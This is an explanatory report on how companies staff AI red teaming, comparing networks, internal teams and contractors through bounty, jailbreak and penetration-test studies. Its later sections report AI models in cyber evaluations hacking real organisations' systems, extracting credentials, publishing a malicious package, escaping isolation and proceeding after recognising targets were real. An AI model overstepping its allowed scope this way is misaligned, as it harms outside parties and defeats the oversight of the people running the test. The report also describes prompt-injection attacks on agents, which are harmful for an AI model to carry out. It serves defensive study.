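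In practice, testers often have the same gaps in their skills. Suppose the travel agency hires twenty people who all work in English and all learned from the same public collections of jailbreaks. None of them will notice a failure that appears only in Arabic. If 40% of flaws are beyond the whole group, and each tester's average chance is still 5%, then each must have a 5/60 chance, or about 8.3%, of finding any flaw in the other 60%. The group's chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw is now

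0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.05/0.6)^20] ≈ 49%

The testers are as good on average as before, but the group's chance has fallen by 15 percentage points. Hiring more people like them can never raise it above 60%, and with forty of them it would be about 58%. The agency could also reach about 58% with twenty people by replacing five of them with testers who have the missing skills. This assumes the five replacements have the same 8.3% chance on the flaws the others can't find, and no chance on the rest.

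On these figures, once the agency has five similar testers, it should give the sixth place to someone who can find the other flaws. But the agency, like OpenAI when it chooses experts, doesn't know which skills it lacks. Recruiting people with different languages, jobs and testing habits helps, though it can't guarantee that anyone will have the right skill.

### What Google got for higher rewards

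*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when Google raised the rewards in its main bounty in July 2024. The top reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive ones stayed the same. The study covers 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. For comparison, it also follows two other Google bounties whose published rewards didn't change. All six authors were affiliated with Google Research, and the data are private.

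After the change, the average number of vulnerabilities rose from 35 to 48 a month. The statistical tests could not establish that the higher rewards caused this overall increase, but the evidence is stronger for the most valuable findings. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose from roughly one every three months to just over three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The two other bounties showed no significant increase in either kind of report.

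These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in the average payment was associated with a 7% rise in flaws found in the most sensitive systems, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 32%. Across all vulnerabilities, the rise was only 0.2%, possibly because easy flaws were already getting about as much attention as they could.

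After the change, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a few of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people, led newcomers to work harder, or drawn good researchers away from other companies' bounties. If many came from other bounties, those companies lost some of what Google gained. Still, a company that wants better findings may do well to raise the reward for the flaws it cares about most before it tries to recruit thousands more people.

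None of this shows whether Google's employees would have missed the same flaws. Wang and colleagues call that a "major open question", because Google also finds flaws through code review, automated tools and engineers who look for them full-time. If one of those engineers would have found a flaw a month later, the bounty let Google learn of it a month sooner. That might still be worth $100,000 if an attacker was about to find the flaw, but it is a different benefit from finding one that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

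### Insiders and outsiders on two browsers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering the question. It covers valid security reports up to September 2022, with 25,358 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports.

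Insiders and outsiders reported different mixes of flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but insiders found the most flaws in the JavaScript compiler, while outsiders found the most in the part that handles the structure of web pages. Outsiders also sent more of the reports that the browser makers rated critical.

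Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement internal teams, which seems right, but their comparison has limits. The internal reports include flaws found by automated tools, so the study doesn't compare employees alone with outsiders. The two groups also didn't search the same code under the same conditions. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in public use, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. Employees and their tools have the first chance to examine new code, so outsiders may partly have been finding the flaws that remained. Finding those flaws is useful, but we can't tell whether employees would have found them with more time.

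Outsiders don't search exactly as attackers do either. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All the Chromium flaws affected public versions. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outsiders seldom reported on. These samples are small, but they suggest that a company should steer researchers towards the parts attackers target. Google's experience suggests that higher rewards for those parts can do this.

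The browser data also help to test the independence assumption. If many researchers found the same flaws, adding more researchers would achieve little. Only about 9% of the flaws in public versions of each browser were reported by a second researcher. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, cites a similar estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of undisclosed flaws each year. This low overlap favours large groups, though it is partly due to repairs, because nobody can rediscover a flaw after it is fixed.

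Rediscoveries were also most common in the first days after the original report, and then became rare. Atefi and colleagues infer that the supply of easy flaws is limited and that other flaws can stay hidden for a long time. This weakens the simple formula in another way. Suppose each tester has a 9.9% chance of finding each flaw in the easier half and a 0.1% chance of finding each flaw in the harder half. The average is still 5%, but twenty independent testers would find only about 45% of the flaws, nearly all of them easy ones.

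### How far a browser resembles an AI system

Some of this evidence should carry over to AI products. The travel agency's assistant has accounts, permissions and booking tools, and a flaw in any of these is much like a flaw in a browser. Outsiders who know how to abuse permissions may well notice flaws the agency's developers have overlooked.

The comparison with browsers is weaker for the AI model itself, because insiders have a bigger advantage. Anyone can read the source code of Chromium or Firefox, so outsiders can examine much of what employees see. Someone testing a commercial AI model usually sees only its answers, while the developer's employees can examine the training data and switch off the safeguards.

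Outsiders may have a bigger advantage in finding the new kinds of failure that, as Sinha and colleagues point out, AI systems bring along with new risks. Many of these failures depend on the user and the country, as the DEF CON judges found. Kennedy and colleagues say the main aim of AI red teaming is to cover the whole "harm surface", meaning all the ways a system might do harm. The employees of one company probably know only some of these ways.

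Overlap between outside and internal findings is also harder to measure in an AI system than in a browser. Two reports on a browser usually describe the same flaw if one repair fixes both. This test doesn't work for an AI flaw that nobody can fully repair, so how much the outsiders seem to add would depend on whether the company counts single attacks or whole classes of attack.

There doesn't appear to be a published study that compares a company's own testers with a group of outsiders on the same AI system under the same conditions. A developer that employs both could run one fairly easily by giving each group the same version and the same number of hours, keeping their reports separate until the end, and then checking which flaws only one group had found. If the flaws weren't dangerous, it could also withhold some of the outsiders' findings from its internal team for a few weeks to see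 whether the team found them unaided.

Interviews suggest that internal teams may overlook some harms. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 people who do red teaming for generative AI, and few mentioned using research on real users to decide which harms to test for. The agency could make the same mistake if its developers tested only the requests they would make themselves, and not what a customer might ask after missing the last ferry. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, though, and outside testers may not consult user research either.

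### People and programs attacking the same AI systems

There is more evidence on how people compare with automated attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where people attack language models in set challenges. The study comes from staff at Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users tried at least one of 30 challenges. Some typed their attacks by hand, and others wrote programs to send them.

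Users solved challenges 47.6% of the time when they relied only on manual attempts and 69.5% of the time when they used any automation. The rate was 76.9% when they relied entirely on automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual attempts. Users tried automation in only about 5% of the roughly 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge.

Automation itself may not have raised the chance of success by 22 percentage points, because people who can write an attack program are probably more skilled than the average user, and those who bother to do so are probably more determined. The method of sorting the attempts may also have made automation look more effective than it was. A simple rule labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, and other classifiers sorted the rest, so a person who stopped after three tries could count as a manual failure.

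Mulla and colleagues recognise that users had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard, which helps to explain why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones took 11.6 minutes. Automated sessions also averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. One program succeeded on its 614th try, long after most people would have given up.

"Automated" here mostly means that a person chose an approach and had a program try variations on it. A program can send the agency's assistant 500 versions of a planted e-mail, but a person first has to come up with the scenario, such as a hotel trying to steal a rival's guests. The results therefore support giving good testers better tools more than replacing them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that established security frameworks could structure and automate much of what companies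 now call AI red teaming, while serious adversarial work still requires varied and realistic scenarios.

Any comparison of human and automated attackers also depends on which people took part and how the researchers counted attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human attackers in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average may understate what a skilled attacker can do. Counting the attempts before the first success is unfair to programs, which may need thousands and still finish sooner. Both points matter for OpenAI's GPT-Red, which did much better than Gray Swan's competitors on a copy of their arena. Beating the competitors' average is less impressive than beating the few people a company would hire.

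Many professionals made little use of these tools in 2025. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated help but did not rely on what was available. Tools have since improved, and developers such as OpenAI now do a great deal of automated testing, so the interviews probably understate current use.

### Ten professionals against AI agents

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues at Stanford University and Gray Swan compared professionals more directly with AI agents that plan and carry out their own attacks. They gave both groups access to a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, which was ordinary computing equipment and not an AI system. Each of the ten professionals received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers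 also ran six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component checks their findings.

Harder and more severe findings earned more points. One of the ten professionals scored highest, and the better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, with nine of its 11 findings valid. The other version finished around the middle, with six of 11 valid. Existing agents mostly did worse than the professionals, and three of them found nothing, two because they refused the task.

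The human results are good evidence for using several people. The ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws, but none found more than 13 of them. Most participants found the same two flaws, while most of the others were found by only one or two people.

The formula for many searchers gives a rough estimate of what the whole group missed. The professionals made 69 valid reports of those 49 flaws. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, these numbers would fit a total of about 87 flaws, with each person having an 8% chance of finding any one of them, and nearly 40 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because two flaws were clearly much easier to find than the rest. Ten people testing one chatbot would probably overlap more than these professionals did, because the professionals could look in different places across 8,000 machines.

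The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found the critical flaw that Synack cites in favour of human testers, which was in a remote-control device they operated through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported minor problems with the same device and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals could, because modern browsers wouldn't load its login page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one strong professional noted a promising server for later and never went back to it.

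Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found all four, so its main weakness was in recognising what was worth pursuing rather than in carrying out the attacks. This suggests that experienced people could help by directing an agent towards places it would otherwise ignore. ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals did, so someone had to check its work.

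Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for reliable statistical tests. The professionals had about ten hours, whereas a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The university's defenders knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues say they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with that of a strong participant. If they ranked this version, its design drew on a competitor's approach to the same network. Gray Swan employs some of the researchers and sells both human and automated testing, so it could benefit commercially from either result.

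### What stronger agents change

The models in that contest are now old. In a preprint review that has not been peer reviewed, Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download could also find and confirm flaws without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. A human network that mainly looks for well-known flaws in ordinary software is therefore probably worth less than it was in 2024.

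Lbath and colleagues also report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that the number of severe flaws among them that had survived for a decade or longer in widely used code rose several-fold. Years of human searching, often with bounties, had not removed these flaws. That is consistent with many searchers sharing the same gaps, though some of the code may have received little attention. Agents may be finding such flaws because they search differently, or because they read even the dullest parts of a program.

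This evidence concerns flaws that someone can confirm by running an attack. It doesn't show that an AI agent can tell when a travel assistant has misled a grieving customer about a refund, or when a recommendation would seem insulting in Jakarta. People who know the customers will probably stay useful longest for that kind of testing. The agency should expect AI agents to do a growing share of the testing for planted e-mails and unsafe permissions, where a program can check whether a booking changed.

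A pool of researchers may also become less varied as its members use more AI. If twenty researchers all ask the same model where to look, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the agency may get little more than it would by running that model itself. Before paying for twenty people, the agency should ask which tools they use and what each person does that the tools don't.

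## Access, secrecy, cost and continuity compared

A company needs its testers to find flaws, but it also has to give them access, pay them, keep its weaknesses private and know who will be responsible for any damage. The table roughly compares the arrangements, assuming competent people in each.

| | Vetted network | Internal team | Contracted team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Little at first | Deepest | Grows during the engagement |
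| Depth of access | Mostly what a user sees | Can include code, logs and unguarded models | Negotiable |
| Speed of start | Days to weeks | Immediate, once the team exists | Depends on the contract |
| Range of skills | Widest | Limited to the staff | Narrow, but chosen for the job |
| Independence | Fairly high, though the host often grades the findings | Lowest | Moderate, since the firm wants more work |
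| Secrecy | Hardest to keep | Easiest to keep | One firm to hold to its promises |
| Predictability of cost | Good for fixed-price tests, poor for open bounties | Good for salaries, poor in emergencies | Good for a fixed fee |
| Memory between tests | Weak unless the same people return | Strongest | Leaves with the firm |
| Accountability | Divided among host, platform and testers | One employer | Clear only if the contract assigns each check |

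### What testers know and can see

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of an internal team. It reports that the company's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Its first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. An employee can learn much of this by reading the design and asking the developers. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing application contained an outdated component that an attacker could have used to reach internal resources. A tester who saw only the application's public page might never have found the component.

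A permanent team can also reuse what it learns on one product when it tests the next. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free tool for automating attacks, and recommends repeated rounds of testing and repair, which are much easier to arrange with permanent staff. But the team also needs subject specialists and people who know the customers' languages and cultures. Unlike most companies, Microsoft is large enough to find many of these people among its own staff. The paper relies on case studies and doesn't count the flaws that outsiders later found in the same products, so it can't show how much the team missed.

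A small outside team can sometimes understand a system almost as well as an insider does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse Gray Swan's competition, used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built. CAISI works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, not as a hired firm, but its team was small and specialised, as a contracted team would be. After the launch, the team found two software flaws that it first thought were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

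A bounty might easily have missed this chain, because two researchers could have reported one flaw each, and a triager could reasonably have rejected both reports for lack of impact. CAISI had experts in ordinary security and in AI agents working on the same problem. A network has both kinds of expert, but they can't combine their findings unless the host lets them work together.

### Cathedral as bounty hunter and partner

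In autumn 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral tested Anthropic through a bounty and then agreed to work directly with another AI developer. Former staff of DOGE, a US government cost-cutting service, had founded Cathedral months earlier. In early October, Cathedral told Anthropic through the bounty for ordinary security flaws that it had got into the company's internal systems.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's systems and failed, then used AI agents that succeeded in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in business software from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, but not Claude's source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and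 that it shut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. Inc. Russia, relaying a Washington Post report, writes that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Anthropic got a valuable warning without negotiating a contract first. But it had little control over who else heard about the problem, because Cathedral's report circulated among government agencies and reached a newspaper.

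On 2 November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own teams in a coming security sprint, a short period when staff focus on finding and fixing flaws. The researchers would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. This lets OpenAI decide beforehand which systems Cathedral may enter, what it may copy and when it must stop. OpenAI's staff can also explain how a system works, so the researchers needn't spend days on approaches that can't work.

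Closer contact makes a testing firm somewhat less independent, because a firm that works beside its client's engineers and hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. Such assessments do this better if the public can see the unfavourable results. The announcement described work that had not begun and gave no price or detailed scope, so it shows how a developer can use a contracted team but not what such a team finds.

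### What tests cost and who learns of them

A buyer can usually predict the cost of a fixed test. At list price, Synack's two-week AI test and the subscription it requires cost $42,400, however many flaws the researchers find. OpenAI's bounty could pay about four times that much for one exceptional flaw. A company with an open bounty needs money in reserve for months when several people find serious flaws.

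Internal work can become very expensive, even though it has no invoice. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, an earlier security sprint mobilised more than 250 people. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the sprint. At an assumed $100 an hour, 250 people working full time would cost $1 million a week. But these employees also repaired flaws, which outside testers can rarely do.

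Secrecy is easier to maintain with employees because the company already controls their accounts and knows who they are. Each additional group with special access makes supervision harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse of about eleven months in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards. The lapse shows how easily a developer can lose track of an exception it has made for a large outside workforce, though it doesn't show that anyone misused the access, and contractors do many jobs besides red teaming.

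Continuity depends partly on pay. The loyalty tiers that Pogorelec describes in OpenAI's bounty give researchers a reason to come back, so a loose pool can retain some of what its members learn. A contracted firm may retain less than its client assumes. After its tests went wrong in 2026, the security firm Irregular said it needed to document its evaluation set-ups better, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

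### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six involved Irregular's environment.

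Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into another machine. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it didn't limit where Claude could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It says neither knew about the connection.

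One scenario involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real website instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. In a separate exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application. It stopped after concluding that the organisation was real.

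Irregular's other clients had similar problems. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta also disclosed a breach during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A specialist firm saves each developer from building its own hacking range, but one mistake at the firm can affect several competing developers.

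### Who was responsible

Irregular ran the environment, so it should have known whether the machines were online. It attributed the clash of names between the fictional target and a real company to "human oversight" and said it normally checks for this. Anthropic wrote the instructions, in which it wrongly stated that there was no internet access. It also accepts that either company could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible. This is a good way to get repairs done, but a future client still can't tell from it which company had agreed to check the connection.

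Irregular's account doesn't settle the question. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had offered three different explanations for the clash of names: its process failed, the real website was obscure, and someone could register a matching name after the test was designed. Rechecking the names regularly would solve only the last problem. Woodward also criticised Irregular for not giving dates for the corrections or naming the people responsible for them. Irregular did not give a total number of incidents.

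Nobody noticed the earliest breach for about three months. US Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was supposed to read them. He complained that the company's first reply had not answered these questions. Two days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the event. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six bad runs.

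A government test that went wrong the same month shows the value of closer monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off their cyber safeguards. It told them which networks were in scope, but not how they could use the open internet. OpenAI says the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute then published how many incidents there were, what happened in them and when they were detected, which Irregular had not done.

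Using employees doesn't remove the risk either. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes internal evaluations in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and attacked a real company. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication between models in late May, but that nobody escalated it. With an internal team, it is clear which company is responsible, but someone there still has to recognise a warning and be able to stop the test.

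### What Anthropic paused and changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found suspicious transcripts. It identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. This speed shows an advantage of internal staff, who could start searching the company's records without negotiating access. But they began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

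Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal evaluations resumed after a short pause. External evaluations of unreleased models resumed once outside partners had new rules to follow. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models practise tasks for rewards. Some were still paused at the end of August.

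Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It had relied mainly on how the environment was configured, so when the configuration was wrong, little else prevented the model from reaching the internet.

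It now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test starts. They should check that the exercise has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look outside the test environment. The instructions have to state what the model is allowed to do, as in "You should not access the internet", because "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has left a connection open. During the test, a monitor given the scope should alert a person and end any run that exceeds it.

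Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable, but someone, or a reliable program, must be able to stop such a test immediately. Anthropic says it will allow these tests on unreleased models case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and halt actions outside the test's scope.

An earlier effort at Anthropic shows how an internal team can focus on the wrong danger. Beginning in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it later admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In a follow-up, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that uses a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no solution within the permitted scope.

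### Whether a distributed network would be safer

Spreading tests among many people could reduce or increase the risk, depending mainly on who runs the test environment. Suppose 50 researchers each build their own, and each has a 2% chance of leaving it connected to the internet. The chance that at least one environment is left connected is about 64%. If they all share one environment with the same 2% chance of error, a mistake is less likely but exposes all 50 researchers' tests. On average, one researcher's tests are exposed either way.

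The shared environment is still the better choice because an expert can check it before every test. Checking 50 home computers is much harder, and a researcher may change a setting after the check. Anthropic's rules for partners would be hard to enforce across a group working from home, particularly if its members used different software to operate the model.

People working by hand would have some advantages over agents running thousands of times. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the registry was real from the effort Mythos 5 needed to publish its package. A person who types one attack at a time also does less damage before someone notices. But members of a network increasingly use agents too. Cathedral's agents had to work on Anthropic's live systems because the bounty covered those systems, and the two companies still disagreed over the rules. With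 50 researchers directing agents, the host could have many such disputes.

A network is a poor choice for testing a powerful model with reduced safeguards if members run the model on their own equipment. Testing is much safer when members attack a product with its safeguards in place, through an environment the host controls. The agreement should also specify who helps a researcher if her agent reaches somebody else's system, because the host's safe harbour won't cover that.

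### Choosing testers for a first assistant

Most companies face a smaller version of this problem. Before anyone at the travel agency had thought of the dishonest hotel, for example, the agency wanted to try its first customer-service assistant on 500 customers in eight weeks. It had three developers and a support desk, but nobody who had tested an AI system, and it hadn't decided which failures would be serious.

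A vetted network could give the agency 20 testers within days. They would probably find well-known weaknesses quickly, and with more time, some would try things the developers hadn't imagined. The agency would have to supply a working copy of the assistant, invented customers and bookings, and someone to answer questions. It would also have to judge the results. If a tester reports that the assistant promised a refund after 30 days, only the agency knows whether that is a mistake or its usual policy. A platform can help write the brief, as HackerOne does in the first week, but its advisers won't know that many of the agency's customers book trips for elderly parents.

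A contracted team of two would bring fewer ideas than a network, but they could spend a week reading the design and sitting with the support desk. They could then list what might go wrong, who would cause it and how much it would matter. For a company with no list of risks, this could be more useful than finding the first few flaws. The agency would have to give them access to the code and several days of its developers' time. The contract should also entitle the agency to the transcripts and test scripts, because otherwise most of what the pair learned will leave with them.

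The agency could also start an internal team, but it is unlikely to hire a good AI tester and teach them the business in eight weeks. In the meantime, its support staff could spend a day asking the assistant last year's awkward questions. They will recognise a wrong baggage allowance faster than a professional hacker would, but will probably be worse at noticing that the assistant has permission to cancel every booking in the system.

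If the agency can afford only one outside test before the pilot, the contracted pair seems the better choice, because nobody at the agency is ready to brief 20 people or sort through their reports. With more money, it could use the pair in the first three weeks, fix what they find, and then have a network test the repaired version. One employee should be responsible for the process from the start, with authority to delay the pilot. During the pilot, the assistant could draft booking changes for a person to approve, which would limit the damage from undetected flaws.

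The agency also has to make its test environment safe. If the copy of the assistant is still connected to the real booking system, a planted e-mail could cancel a real family's holiday. The contract should name one person to try to reach the live system from the test copy before the testers arrive, and another to watch for changes to real bookings while they work.

### When to build a permanent team

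After the pilot, the agency can compare the cost of repeated outside tests with the cost of employing a tester. Suppose an experienced tester costs $200,000 a year in total. An outside test costs $26,400 at Synack's list price, and briefing the researchers and checking repairs might take another $8,600 of staff time, for a total of $35,000. If the $16,000 subscription covers a year, five tests cost $191,000 and six cost $226,000, so the employee is cheaper than six tests a year. Hiring the employee and still buying one outside test costs $251,000, which is less than the cost of seven outside tests.

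How often the assistant changes may matter more than this sum. If outsiders test it every 13 weeks, an average of six and a half weeks will pass between a new flaw appearing and the next test. That delay may be acceptable for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours. But if the assistant can issue refunds and its developers change its instructions every Friday, the agency needs someone who can test it that afternoon. A steady flow of outside reports or plans for a second AI product would also be good reasons to hire.

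The permanent tester shouldn't replace the outsiders, because one person will soon get used to how the assistant behaves. Like OpenAI, the agency can have its own staff set the priorities and reuse what outsiders find. Its tester writes the brief, reproduces each valid finding and adds it to a set of tests that runs before every release, so outsiders spend less time rediscovering old flaws.

These regular tests need enough repetitions. Suppose a planted e-mail used to change a booking once in 20 attempts, and the agency wants the rate below one in 200. The program should run about 600 attempts, because that many in a row without the attack succeeding would establish the lower rate with 95% confidence. It should also try new versions of the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker reads each response,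 drops the attacks that fail and develops those that work. An agency could start with something simpler, such as 50 rewordings of each reported attack.

If an employee writes every brief, outsiders who follow it closely may share that employee's blind spots. The agency could leave a third of the paid hours free of set targets and invite a few new testers each time. It could also withhold the list of earlier findings from some of them. They will report some flaws the agency already knows about, but they will also look in places the list would have led them to skip.
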